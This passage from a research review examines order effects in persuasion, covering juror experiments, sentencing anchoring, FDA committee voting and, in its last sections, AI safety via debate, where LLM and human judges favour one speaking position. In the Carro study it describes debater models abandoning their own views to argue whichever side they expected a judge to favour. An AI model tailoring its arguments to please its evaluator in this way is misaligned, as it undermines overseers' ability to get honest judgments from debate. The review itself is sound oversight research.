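Physicians have shown a similar pattern. *A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* (2012) reports an experiment by Bergus and colleagues in which 315 physicians estimated the chance that a woman had an infection. Their average estimate started at 67%. Among those who read her history and examination findings first, it rose to 78%, then fell to 51% after they read the laboratory results. Among those who read the laboratory results first, it fell to 44%, then rose to 59% after they read the history and examination findings.

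A larger drop from a higher starting point isn't necessarily a mistake, because under Bayes' rule the size of a drop in percentage points depends on the starting point. Odds allow a fairer comparison. The laboratory results divided the average odds of infection by about 2.6 when they came first and by about 3.4 when they came last. If each item had changed the odds by the same factor in last place as in first, both groups would have finished at about 58%. Nearly all the order effect therefore came from physicians giving the laboratory results more weight at the end. But the result may be fragile. *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making* (Wojciechowski, White and colleagues, 2025) reports that Heard and colleagues found no order effect in 2018 when they repeated the task with a different presentation. Heard and colleagues suspected that asking for an initial estimate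 had contributed to the earlier result.

### Does it help to wait until the end?

Hogarth and Einhorn distinguished step-by-step judgment, in which the listener gives an opinion after every item, from end-of-sequence judgment, in which the listener gives one opinion after hearing everything. A listener who waits until the end adjusts their belief once, for the combined evidence. In the juror example, +0.6 and −0.6 would cancel and the belief would stay at 0.5, unless the juror weighted the two cases unevenly.

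They expected uneven weighting. For short, simple tasks, they predicted primacy when people judge at the end and recency when people judge step by step. For complex tasks, they predicted recency in both cases, because holding all the evidence in mind is hard and people would update as they went even if nobody asked them to. A trial is a complex task by their definition.

Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie offered a different account of jurors, known as the story model. Jurors who wait until the end to decide build a narrative that connects the events causally, then choose the verdict that fits it. Their verdict depends on how well the evidence fits together, so which side went first should make little difference. Order within a side's case can still matter, because evidence is easier to turn into a story if it is presented in story order.

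Qiao and Lagnado, in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, tested the two kinds of judgment on the same case, loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an English mother whose murder conviction was quashed on appeal in 2003. In Study 1, 159 participants read a neutral summary, then four items of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence, with either side first. One group of 81 estimated the probability of guilt and gave a verdict after every item. The other 78, the "end-of-sequence" group, did so only after each set of four, so they too gave an opinion halfway through.

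In the step-by-step group, the final probability of guilt averaged 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did, and the verdicts also depended on the order. In the other group, neither the probabilities nor the verdicts differed significantly between the two orders. This contradicts the prediction that people facing a complex task will give more weight to what they hear last, however they respond. It doesn't establish that order had no effect, because the reported test statistic implies a gap of roughly 5 percentage points in this group, with a margin of error of about 10.

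Qiao and Lagnado also asked participants how likely each item of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if not. They used these answers to calculate what each participant should have believed under Bayes' rule. Participants' step-by-step estimates largely matched the calculations, despite the 19-point order effect. If people combined the evidence correctly but still reached different conclusions, they must have assessed the evidence itself differently depending on the order, so a listener can be consistent at every step and still favour the last speaker.

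In Study 2, participants judged the first side's evidence item by item and then received the second side's evidence all at once. Qiao and Lagnado recruited 95 people and analysed data from 93. The final probability of guilt averaged 60.7% with the prosecution last and 55.4% with the defence last, a difference that chance could easily explain, and the verdicts did not differ significantly. Qiao and Lagnado conclude that the last side gains only if the listener judges its evidence step by step. Both studies fit that conclusion, but the 5-point gap in Study 2 still favours the last side, and the margin of error again extends to about 15 points. Study 2 also had no group that judged everything step by step, so the conclusion depends on comparing its participants with different people in Study 1.

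Wojciechowski and colleagues found a recency effect more widely, including among judges. They gave summaries of six real Polish criminal cases to 40 judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 people without legal training. Each summary had an incriminating part and an exonerating part, in either order, and everyone rated the suspect's guilt at the end. When the incriminating part came last, the final rating on a scale from 0 to 1 was higher by 0.21 among lay people, 0.14 among judges, 0.12 among prosecutors and 0.08 among attorneys. The differences between groups were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that legal experience protects against the effect.

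For half of the cases, participants also rated guilt after the first part. This moved their final ratings further towards the second part, making the order effect larger. The participants read the booklets unsupervised, mostly at home, but psychology students showed the same order effect under supervision.

An early opinion can also work against the last speaker. Wojciechowski and colleagues cite an experiment by Carlson and Russo in which mock jurors who had formed a tentative verdict interpreted later evidence to fit it. They also cite an experiment in which people who judged guilt frequently were less likely to abandon their initial belief. Asking for an opinion halfway through can give the second side more to contrast with, or it can give the listener a position to defend. The more recent trial experiments support the first possibility, but too weakly to treat it as a general rule.

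### The last word in court

Courts differ on which side speaks last. English rules let the defendant make final representations before the verdict, while in US federal trials the prosecution has a final rebuttal. In Germany, the prosecution first demands a sentence and the defence then recommends its own.

Older trial experiments suggest, though not unanimously, that the side heard last has an advantage. Weld and Roff in 1938, Anderson in 1959 (using successive judgments) and Furnham in 1986 all found recency effects, meaning that later evidence had more influence. In a 2005 experiment by Costabile and Klein, mock jurors convicted more often when a crucial piece of incriminating evidence came from the last witness instead of the first, even if the evidence was inadmissible. The jurors' better memory for late evidence may explain part of this effect. But Donald Pennington reported in 1982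 that participants were more likely to convict when the incriminating witnesses came first, and Wells and colleagues found in 1985 that the defence did better by presenting its case early.

Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2005), in *The Last Word in Court*, argued that speaking last is a hidden disadvantage for the German defence because of anchoring, in which a number people have just considered pulls their own estimate towards it. In the first part of the experiment, which Englich (2006) describes in *Blind or Biased?*, defence lawyers read a rape case in which the prosecutor demanded either 12 or 34 months in prison. Their own recommendations ranged from acquittal to 30 months, and were longer after the 34-month demand. None reported trying to accommodate the prosecutor, and some had been aiming for the lowest sentence possible.

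In the second part, experienced judges and prosecutors read the same case with one of the two demands and a defence lawyer's response to it, which recommended a sentence. Acting as the judge, they also gave longer sentences after the higher demand. The demand influenced them mostly through the defence's recommendation, which was supposed to counter it.

The 2005 experiment showed that an opening demand can shape the reply, but the prosecution always spoke first, so it couldn't test whether judges give more weight to the first number or the last. Englich and Rost tested this in later experiments by swapping the order of fixed demands. Judges gave lower sentences when the defence's demand came first. In a shoplifting case where the defence always asked for one month, raising the prosecution's demand from three months to nine increased the sentence only if the prosecution spoke first. Englich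 concluded that defendants might be better off if their lawyers spoke first.

Imhoff and Nickolaus tested the same idea in a larger, preregistered experiment, publishing their predictions and planned analysis beforehand. They asked 475 German law students to pass sentence in a manslaughter case. The booklet contained the evidence and both closing speeches, with one side's demand on the front of a page and the other's on the back. All figures are in months.

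| Prosecution's demand | Defence's demand | Average sentence, prosecution first | Average sentence, defence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 75 | 89.5 | 87.9 |
| 153 | 75 | 102.9 | 102.6 |
| 153 | 27 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

Both sides' demands influenced the sentence, and their order made almost no difference. When the prosecution spoke first, the sentences in the first two rows differed by 13 months even though the defence asked for 75 months in both, so the prosecution's demand mattered. The defence's demand mattered too, because the sentences in the second and third rows differed by 18 months with the same prosecution demand. Averaged over the three pairs of demands, the sentences in the two orders were less than a week apart, with a margin of error of about four and a half months.

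Sentences were much more spread out when the two sides' demands were far apart, which suggests that some students followed the prosecution and others the defence. The averages therefore don't show that individual students chose sentences midway between the demands.

Imhoff and Nickolaus's evidence against a first-speaker advantage with fixed demands is stronger than Englich and Rost's evidence for one, because Imhoff and Nickolaus report their full design and numbers and committed to their predictions in advance. However, their participants were students and could turn back to the first demand before deciding. Imhoff and Nickolaus defend letting them turn back by arguing that German judges take notes and have both demands in front of them when they decide.

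The two lines of research are compatible because the prosecutor's demand can influence what the defence recommends even if the judge gives no extra weight to either position in the order. In Imhoff and Nickolaus's analysis, each extra month the prosecution demanded added about 0.29 months to the sentence, and each extra month the defence recommended added about 0.37. If a prosecutor demands ten more months and the defence recommends five more in response, the sentence rises by about 2.9 months directly and another 1.8 through the defence. The prosecutor therefore gains by speaking first. A defence lawyer who settles on a recommendation before hearing the prosecutor would avoid the second increase and could still speak last.

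### When the last message wins

A lone listener is most likely to side with the last message if it conflicts with what came before, if the earlier side has had time to fade from memory, and if the listener decides soon after hearing it. Giving an opinion after each item also tends to help the last speaker. This complicates the use of human judges in AI debates, because asking for the judge's opinion along the way, as Irving and colleagues proposed, may increase the swings it is meant to detect.

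How hard the listener thinks has a less predictable effect. Smith cites work by Wegener and colleagues in which people who were willing and able to think about a message showed primacy, while those who weren't showed recency. In Carney and Banaji's *First Is Best* (2012), however, haste favoured the first option. People at a Boston train station who had about a second to choose between two similar pieces of bubble gum took the first one 62% of the time, compared with 51% for those who thought about it. Choosing gum doesn't involve weighing arguments, so this result may have little bearing on debates. Smith also describes research by Tetlock, which found that both primacy and recency diminish when people feel responsible for getting the decision right.

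Speaking last also helps little without a good case. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, discuss a juror who hears a prosecutor offer only one witness with circumstantial evidence. The juror may become less convinced of guilt, because a prosecutor with better evidence would presumably have used it. A weak closing argument can likewise lower the listener's opinion of that side, and the speaker has no further turn to repair the damage.

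## When people deliberate as a group, do early or late speakers gain influence?

In the experiments with a single listener, the speakers never changed sides. A prosecutor who has heard the defence still asks for a conviction. In a group discussion, the speakers are also listeners, and someone who speaks late may have changed their mind before their turn.

Most of the evidence from group discussions suggests that early speakers gain influence, although people often assume that later speakers do. Much of this evidence is correlational, but the evidence for late speakers is even weaker. No known experiment isolates a gain in influence from speaking last.

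### How a late speaker can lose influence before speaking

Suppose Ann and Ben disagree about whether to approve a drug, and each would adopt the other's view 40% of the time after hearing it. Ann speaks first. In 40% of cases Ben adopts her view, so he agrees with her when he speaks and she never hears his original argument. In the other 60%, Ben argues for his own view, and Ann adopts it 40% of the time. They both end up with Ann's view in 40% of cases and Ben's in 24%, and they still disagree in the remaining 36%. If a coin toss settles those cases, Ann's view wins 58% of the time overall.

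Ann gains from going first even though she and Ben are equally persuasive and equally easy to persuade. For Ben to break even, his argument would have to persuade Ann two thirds of the time, while hers persuades him 40% of the time. Only a very strong recency effect would make up that difference. Ann's advantage disappears if Ben has to present his original view whether or not he still holds it, because each then always hears the other's case. Advocates in court do this, which is one reason findings about lone listeners may not carry over to groups.

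People may also become harder to persuade once they have spoken. In a 1955 experiment by Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard, people who gave their own judgment before hearing other people's were much less likely to follow the others, especially if they had given it publicly (discussed in Hewitt, Kane and Garry, 2013, *Speaking order predicts memory conformity after accounting for exposure to misinformation*). The last member of a committee to speak may therefore find it harder to persuade the others, who have all taken public positions.

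The anchoring model described earlier also relies on speakers losing influence before they speak, and information cascades have a similar effect. These models don't establish whether real groups behave this way.

### First proposals and early votes

Research on "first advocacy" tests whether the first proposal in a discussion predicts what the group decides. McGuire, Kiesler and Siegel (1987) had groups of three choose between risky options, either face to face or through networked computers. The first proposal predicted the group's decision when people met in person, but not when they typed. Weisband (1992) also compared face-to-face and computer discussion in groups of three, and again the first advocate had more influence face to face.

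The first proposal may predict a group's decision without influencing it. People in these groups chose when to speak, and the first speaker may have voiced what most members already thought. The proposal would then match the decision even if nobody listened to it. The difference between spoken and computer discussions counts somewhat against this explanation, since a popular view should be popular on a computer too. But people at keyboards can all write at once, so being first may be a weaker sign of who was keenest to speak, and members may not have read the first message before writing their own.

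James Davis and colleagues came closer to controlling the order in mock jury experiments published in 1988 and 1989. In the 1988 work, six-person juries that were evenly split on guilt took a straw poll, voting one at a time. When the three jurors on one side voted first, the fourth juror heard three opposing votes before voting, and some jurors in that position switched. The 1989 experiments also varied the initial split of opinion.

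A fourth juror who switches gives the earlier voters' view a majority, which suggests that the earlier voters influenced the result. These experiments are sometimes cited as evidence for the power of late or pivotal voters instead, because the fourth vote can turn a tie into a majority.

Some research has examined speaking order in deliberation, including a conference paper by Itzkowitz, Sorkin and Luan (2003), *Group Decision, Deliberation, and Speaking Order*. The claim that late speakers gain influence still lacks an experiment that records each member's private view beforehand, assigns the speaking order at random, and finds that the group's decision matches the last speaker's original view more often than the first speaker's.

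### When witnesses compare memories

The most detailed numbers come from Hewitt and colleagues, who reanalysed five experiments, with 400 participants in total, in which pairs of people tried to remember a film. Each pair sat together wearing polarizing glasses and unknowingly watched slightly different versions. In one film, for example, one person saw the main character steal a wallet and the other saw him put it back. The versions differed in eight such details. The pair then discussed questions about four of them, without having to agree, and afterwards each person took a memory test alone.

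For each detail, Hewitt and colleagues recorded who first offered any information, whether each person heard the partner's conflicting version, and whether they later chose that version in the test. Second speakers were much more likely to hear a conflicting version (odds ratio 6.8). This is nearly inevitable, because the second speaker always hears what the first one says, but the first hears a conflicting version only if the second contradicts them.

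The more interesting comparison leaves out everyone who heard no conflicting version. Second speakers still adopted their partner's version more often.

| Experiment | First speakers who adopted the partner's version | Second speakers who adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 76% |
| 2 | 35% | 67% |
| 3 | 28% | 57% |
| 4 | 33% | 54% |
| 5 | 31% | 48% |

In the pooled counts from all five, 31% of first speakers and 57% of second speakers were misled. Hewitt and colleagues report a combined odds ratio of 3.6 and describe second speakers as over three times more likely to be misled, but that confuses odds with probabilities. By the pooled counts, second speakers were a little under twice as likely to be misled, which is still a large difference.

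The pairs chose who spoke first, so Hewitt and colleagues checked whether first speakers simply had better memories, using the four details that each pair had not discussed as a baseline. People who spoke first more often were no more accurate on these details. They were more confident in only one of the five experiments, in which the experimenters had led some participants to believe they could see the film better than their partner. The pattern also remained when the researchers excluded participants whose beliefs about their partner's credibility might have mattered.

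Second speakers were more likely to agree aloud with their partner's version during the discussion, and once the analysis adjusted for this, speaking order no longer predicted the test answers. Speaking order comes before the agreement, so Hewitt and colleagues reasonably treat the agreement as a step in the process rather than a rival explanation. The second speaker goes along with the first, then gives the same answer later when alone.

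They conclude that the analysis can't establish cause. For instance, more extraverted people might both speak first and resist suggestion. The baseline test also leaves a gap because it compares people rather than their memories of particular details. The first speaker on a detail had, by definition, offered some information about it, but some second speakers may have stayed quiet because they remembered nothing about it. A person with no memory of a detail has little reason to reject someone else's account.

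Hewitt and colleagues still lean towards a causal explanation because of a 2011 experiment by Daniel Wright and Marianna Carlucci. People who watched two others recall an event rated the first speaker as more confident and more accurate, even when it was clear that the speakers hadn't chosen the order, so self-selection doesn't explain the result. The finding also conflicts with the idea that lone listeners generally favour what they heard last, though judging which witness to believe is a different task from weighing two cases.

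### Small groups talk, large groups listen

In a free discussion people speak many times, so there may be no meaningful "last speaker". Who influences whom then depends on other things, including the size of the group.

In *Group Discussion as Interactive Dialogue or as Serial Monologue*, Fay, Garrod and Carletta (2000) randomly assigned 150 students to ten groups of five and ten groups of ten. Everyone read about a case of student plagiarism and ranked 13 issues by importance, such as the extent of the copying. The groups discussed the case for about 20 minutes, and then each member ranked the issues again according to what the group had said and agreed. The experimenters compared members' second rankings with one another, adjusting for how much the members had agreed before the discussion.

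In groups of five, members' rankings were closest to those of the people they had exchanged the most turns with, and the person who talked most had no special influence. In groups of ten, members agreed more with the most talkative person than with the fifth most talkative, and it made no difference whom they had exchanged turns with.

The transcripts showed why. Small groups held something like a series of two-person conversations. In 42% of their three-turn sequences, the first speaker also took the third turn, compared with 29% in the large groups. Speakers in small groups also interrupted each other more and took shorter turns, with an average of 17 words against 22. In a second experiment, 100 other students listened to recordings of the discussions. Those who heard a large group agreed more with each other about what had mattered in the discussion than those who heard a small group.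 Fay and colleagues take this to mean that people in large groups speak to the whole room, while people in small groups speak mainly to whoever they are answering.

Neither pattern gives a speaker an advantage simply for going last. In a group of five, a late contribution might mainly affect the person it answers. In a group of ten, a member who waits until the end has probably said less than the dominant speaker. But in the second ranking, participants judged what had been important *in the discussion*, and the most talkative person contributes the most to it, so some of the agreement with that person may reflect an accurate memory of the meeting rather than a change of opinion about plagiarism.

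### Drug advisory committees before and after 2007

The best field evidence comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which asks committees of outside experts for advice on difficult applications for drugs and medical devices. Members hear presentations, discuss the evidence, and vote on questions such as whether a drug is safe enough to approve. Before August 2007, they usually voted aloud in turn, explaining their votes as they went. At a 1999 meeting about the painkiller Vioxx, the member the chairman called on first replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

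Since then, members have generally pressed buttons at the same time and explained their votes only after the count, to keep early votes from influencing later ones. Secret ballots would also have done this, but FDA guidance generally rules them out because the public should know which expert holds which opinion.

In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, Newham and Midjord (2021) analysed 10,466 votes on 813 questions about drugs from 1996 to 2014. Committees were unanimous on 48% of questions when they voted in sequence and on 29% when they voted together. Experts also agree when the evidence is clear, so to separate that from herding, they fitted a model in which every member has some private information and a proportion of members also take the earlier votes into account. They used the simultaneous votes to estimate how members behave when they can't see each other's choices, and the exact sequence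 of yes and no votes before 2007 to estimate how far members followed one another.

About half of the members took earlier votes into account, according to the model, but only about 9% of sequential votes were herd votes, meaning that the member would have voted the other way on their own information. The second figure is lower because earlier votes often agree with what a member already thinks or aren't one-sided enough to outweigh it. Temporary members were more inclined to follow than regular ones (55% versus 38%), possibly because they had less experience.

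Members can only copy votes that have already been cast, so all of this influence runs from earlier voters to later ones. The voting order was also closer to random than the order in most of the laboratory discussions. It followed the seating plan, and members typically changed seats between meetings. Newham and Midjord found no relation between the order and members' characteristics, such as education or regular membership.

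A herding rate of 9% can make unanimous votes much more common without often changing the result. The committees averaged about 13 votes per question, so 9% is about one herd vote per question. One vote is enough to turn 12 to 1 into 13 to 0, but it reverses the result only when the committee is almost evenly divided. Consistent with this, the average majority was 87% under sequential voting and 84% under simultaneous voting. Early voters did have an advantage on these committees, but it mostly widened the margin, which could still mislead the FDA about how confident its experts were.

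In simulations with the estimated model, the votes as a whole were more likely to point to the right answer when members voted simultaneously. The difference was greater when members had poor information and when they treated every earlier vote as if it were independent.

#### Did the discussion change too?

The model leaves out the long discussion that came before the votes. Chan and Markou, in *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, studied the transcripts of 563 meetings between 1999 and 2016, including meetings about devices. They also found that the share of unanimous votes fell after the switch, from about 45% to 26%, or to 32% after adjusting for differences in the products, questions and committee members. To measure how broad each discussion was, they used software that places words with similar meanings close together, then calculated how widely the words from each meeting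 were spread.

Discussions became broader after the switch, and this accounted for just over half of the adjusted fall in unanimity. Chan and Markou suggest that members who expect to hear their colleagues vote first have less reason to question them beforehand. When everyone votes at the same time, members can only find out what the others know during the discussion. In line with this, the share of questions that named another committee member rose from 8.0% to 9.9%, and speaking time became more equal.

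If they are right, a sequential vote can affect a group before anyone votes. But the evidence doesn't rule out herding. The remaining fall in unanimity was not statistically significant, but the estimate was so imprecise that herding could still account for a large part of the overall fall. It is also hard to tell whether broader discussion causes split votes, because a difficult application might lead to both.

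Chan and Markou also looked at what happened to 215 new drugs that the committees had recommended and the FDA had approved. Manufacturers or regulators later withdrew 6 of the 70 drugs from the period of sequential voting for safety or effectiveness reasons, compared with 5 of the 145 from the later period. Chance could explain that difference. The difference was larger for new boxed warnings, the FDA's most serious kind of safety label. Among drugs that came to market without one, 14 of 43 from the sequential period eventually received one, compared with 6 of 68 from the later period. The committees hadn't become stricter, since they recommended 67% of new drugs before the switch and 72% after it.

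Drugs approved later have had less time for safety problems to emerge, but the fall in new boxed warnings remained after adjusting for this. The larger problem is that every committee switched voting procedures at the same time, so there is no comparison group. The FDA was also tightening its conflict-of-interest rules in those years. Chan and Markou adjusted for the conflicts they could measure and got similar results for unanimity and breadth in a narrower period around 2007. This strengthens the evidence, but the link between voting order and safer drugs is still tentative.

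#### Late speakers in the minority

Even when a group votes simultaneously, its members still speak in some order. David Broniatowski and Christopher Magee studied speaking order in *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?*, using meetings of a panel on heart and circulatory devices from 1997 to 2005. Members whose seats made them speak later were significantly more likely to end up on the losing side of the vote. This was true for both sequential and simultaneous votes, though the evidence was weaker for simultaneous ones. Broniatowski told MIT News that someone has to speak first and will probably have some influence.

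This is the most direct field evidence on speaking order, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that late speakers generally gain influence. Simple herding doesn't seem to explain it either, because late speakers who followed the crowd would end up in the majority. The result may partly reflect Broniatowski and Magee's decision to include only meetings where the panel was divided. If all the late speakers agreed with the earlier ones, the vote was unanimous and the meeting was excluded. In the remaining meetings, early speakers may have persuaded enough colleagues to form a majority, leaving the late dissenters outnumbered. Seats on this particular panel could also have been related to members' expertise or opinions, in which case speaking late would be associated with being in the minority without causing it.

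## When two AI debaters face a judge, does the second one win?

Unlike committee members, debaters must each argue for the same side until the end. The second debater therefore can't be won over before its turn, and it reads the first debater's argument before replying. In two experiments, AI judges favoured the side that spoke last, but the larger test with AI debaters didn't separate the effect of speaking order from the effect of the side each debater argued for. In a 2026 study, human judges favoured the side that spoke first, but that study has a similar flaw.

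### What the last statement is supposed to do

Irving and colleagues proposed debate mainly as a way to train AI systems. Two copies of a model debate many questions, and the judge's verdict is the reward, so the model learns to make winning arguments. If speaking order affects the verdict, the training partly rewards a copy for when it speaks.

The debaters alternate turns so that each claim gets a reply. Suppose Alice claims that there are 170 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. The judge can add, and can test whether a single number is prime, but can't check the total. Alice must also state how many of the primes are below 500. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half of the range is wrong, and Bob points out a half where it is. Alice then splits that half in two, and they repeat the process. After about ten splits, they disagree about a single number, which the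 judge can test.

Speaking last gives no advantage in this debate, because the judge can check the final claim without help. Irving and colleagues show that, with perfect play, such debates can settle any problem in PSPACE using a judge who makes only quick checks. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

If each side gets three turns, a debate about a moral dilemma may end on a claim that the judge can't check and the opponent can't answer.

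### Moving second in a game of pixels

The 2018 proposal included one small experiment, in which two programs debated which digit a handwritten image showed. Both programs saw the whole image, but the judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels they revealed. They took turns revealing one pixel each, up to a total of four or six. The honest program argued for the true digit and the liar for a false one. In one version, the liar had to name the false digit in advance. In the other, the liar won if the classifier chose any wrong digit.

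Each player moved first in some games and second in others, which is equivalent to swapping the order. The last column below averages the honest player's and the liar's win rates when each moved second.

| Pixels | Liar names a digit in advance | Honest player wins moving first | Honest player wins moving second | Second player's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No | 51.0% | 68.4% | 58.7% |
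| 4 | Yes | 83.8% | 86.7% | 51.5% |
| 6 | No | 67.4% | 81.5% | 57.1% |
| 6 | Yes | 87.4% | 90.4% | 51.5% |

With perfect play, moving second can't hurt in this game. A player with a winning plan for moving first can use the same plan when moving second by ignoring the opponent's latest pixel at each turn. The opponent, now moving first, has to choose each pixel with less information than if they had moved second.

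Moving second helped the honest player much less when the liar had to name a digit in advance. It raised the honest player's odds of winning by only a quarter to a third, whereas it roughly doubled them when the liar didn't have to commit. The honest player was already winning most of the games with a commitment, but the gap in odds suggests that this isn't the only reason the advantage was smaller.

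The classifier received all the pixels at once, with no record of who revealed them or when. The order of the evidence therefore couldn't affect its verdict, and the whole advantage came from the chance to respond. Real debates differ in many ways. In particular, debaters can make false statements, whereas a revealed pixel is always genuine.

### GPT-3.5 and the closing side

In an early test of AI judges, *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, Liu, Liu and He (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 written debates between people on the website debate.org and asked which side had won. They chose 1,300 debates so that each side spoke last in half of them and the side that spoke last had won the audience vote half the time. A judge that favoured the last speaker no more than the audience did should have chosen that side about half the time.

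GPT-3.5 chose the side that spoke last in 63% to 67% of the debates, depending on how the prompt labelled the sides (such as "A" and "B" or "Pro" and "Con"). GPT-4 chose it in 53% to 55%. Separately, both models tended to choose whichever side the question at the end of the prompt named second, even though the debate itself stayed the same.

Both models are now old, so these results are weak evidence about current ones. The design also can't show why the closing side did better, because its last speech was both an unanswered reply and the text closest to the request for a verdict.

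The website's human audience may also have favoured the closing side. In a larger sample, predicting that the closing side would always win matched 67.5% of audience verdicts. But the side opposing the motion closed about 78% of the debates and also won most of them, so it is hard to separate the effect of closing from the effect of opposing the motion. The second speaker had also accepted someone else's challenge, and people may accept challenges they expect to win. Any preference the audience had for the closing side was weaker than GPT-3.5's.

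### Five pairings out of six

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test with AI debaters in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They started with 300 questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should ignore a struggling student's cheating. They asked four models for their views several times, in different words, and kept the 145 questions that each model answered consistently. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was the judge.

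Every model debated every other model, for a total of six pairings. In the sequential debates, each debater had three turns of about 200 words. The second debater could answer all three of the opener's speeches, but the opener could answer only two of the second debater's. In the simultaneous debates, each debater could answer two of the other's speeches.

Each pair of models debated each question twice in the sequential format, swapping who spoke first, for a total of 290 debates per pair. If order made no difference, the second debater would win about 145 of them, and a win rate above about 56% would be unlikely to occur by chance. The second debater won significantly more than half the debates in five of the six pairs. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, where o3 won 76% of the debates. Speaking order is less likely to change the winner in such an uneven match.

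Carro and colleagues describe this as a systematic bias in the judge towards the second debater. They couldn't test it by swapping the order of the finished speeches, as experimenters do with independent texts, because the second speech replies to the first. If the second debater writes, "My opponent forgets that the student was warned twice," a judge who reads that speech first hasn't yet seen the argument it answers. So the researchers had to rerun each debate with the other model opening, which could change every speech.

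#### The opener picked the side

Before each sequential debate, the model speaking first chose which side to defend, and the other model got the opposite side. In the rerun, the models swapped speaking order, and the new first speaker chose its side. When both models preferred the same side, each model argued both sides across the two debates, but the preferred side went first both times.

This might matter less if the openers had picked the stronger side, but they often abandoned their own view for the side they thought the judge would like. The experimenters also wanted to test whether models would adapt their position to the judge's views, so they gave each model a misleading description of the judge that clashed with its own view. A model that put duty before revenge, for instance, might be told that the judge was vindictive and approved of vigilante justice.

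The actual judge had no such personality. Its instructions were to be analytical and objective, and it may well have shared the debaters' ordinary views on these dilemmas. If so, the opener would have been arguing for revenge in front of a judge inclined towards duty. The opener would also have been arguing against its own view, and Carro and colleagues found that all four models were less persuasive when they did this.

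The judge's verdicts depended heavily on which side a debater argued. Over the 12 sequential debates on each question, it chose the same side 85.9% of the time on average, whoever argued for it. A judge might prefer one side of every question and pick it 86% of the time, regardless of speaking order. If openers chose the other side on 60 of 100 questions, the second debater would win 60 × 0.86 + 40 × 0.14, or about 57 debates. That would pass the 56% threshold even though speaking order had no effect.

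Carro and colleagues argue that differences in assignment can't explain the result, because each debater argued both sides and opened at least once. This addresses differences between the models but not between the sides. Elsewhere they acknowledge that the models didn't always exchange sides.

The debates in which the two models chose opposite sides would give a much better test, because each model kept its side in the rerun and only the speaking order changed. If the second debater also won most of these debates, the explanation based on sides would fail. Carro and colleagues do not report the results of these debates separately.

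The experiment is therefore good evidence that the second debater won more often under this procedure, but much weaker evidence that speaking second was the reason. It also used only one judge model.

### Does reading the opponent first help?

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran debates on nine sets of questions with known answers, including reading comprehension, science, mathematics and logic. The debaters, Alice and Bob, argued for opposing answers. In both the sequential and simultaneous formats, Alice's speech came before Bob's in the transcript. The formats differed only in whether Bob had read Alice's latest speech before writing his own, so comparing them separates the effect of reading the opponent's speech from the effect of position in the transcript.

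They found no significant difference between the formats in how often the judge chose the right answer, and concluded that Bob's potential advantage was unimportant. This is reasonable for accuracy, but Bob may still have had an advantage. The experimenters randomly decided whether the first answer was the right one, so an advantage for Bob would push the judge toward the right answer in about half of the debates and away from it in the other half, leaving average accuracy much the same.

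Kenton and colleagues also found that judges often favoured the answer in one position, and more so in debates than when they answered questions alone. This happened even in simultaneous debates, where neither debater has an extra reply. Position here covers both the order of the speeches and the order of the answer options, so either could cause the bias.

Some of their other results suggest that replies had little influence on the judges. Cutting debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect on accuracy, even though a simultaneous debate with one round has no replies. The researchers also read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge had made its own logical error, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument. If judges make poor use of replies, an extra reply may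 not help a debater much.

### Human judges and four detective stories

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested human judges with debates about four short detective stories, such as one about the theft of a diamond necklace at a party. In each debate, one AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers of the original story had blamed. Each debater described the case, made its argument, and then gave a rebuttal. The judges hadn't read the story, so they had to decide from the debate alone.

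The researchers mainly tested whether rhetorical tricks, such as jargon, padding and fallacies, could sway the verdict. For each story, they created one plain debate and 16 versions in which one side used a trick. The tricks moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. The analysis covered 369 people, each of whom judged one debate and could earn a small bonus for naming the real culprit.

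Speaking order seemed to matter more than the tricks. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the plain debates, the figures were 75% and 32%. Liu and colleagues call this a first-speaker advantage and say their design balanced speaking order, so nothing else could explain it.

However, they balanced the speaking order across the stories and never swapped it within one. The side accusing the real culprit always spoke first in the stories about a missing quarterback and the necklace, and always second in the stories about a missing briefcase and a stolen trophy. The gap between 63% and 41% may therefore partly reflect differences between the stories. The plain debates have the same problem, and there were only four of them.

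The stories differed in difficulty. Among the 242 participants whose explanations the researchers analysed, accuracy was 72% for the quarterback story, 66% for the necklace, 51% for the trophy and 29% for the briefcase. One piece of physical evidence made a large difference in the necklace story, where people who based their verdict on physical evidence were right in 29 of 34 cases and the others in 4 of 16. The culprit in the briefcase story is one of four train porters, and the evidence against him consists of hints about age, manners and a well-pressed uniform.

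The reported p-value, below 0.001, treats the participants as independent, so it can't account for the small number of stories. The true side opened in two of the four stories. If order had no effect and the researchers chose those two at random, they would have picked the two easiest one time in six, because there are six possible pairs.

Liu and colleagues also found that people chose the side using a trick 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. Every story contributes to both figures, so differences in difficulty between stories don't explain the gap. The result may not be separate support, though, because the same side opened in every version of a story. The gap would also appear if the opening sides had the more believable cases.

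### The same debates with AI judges

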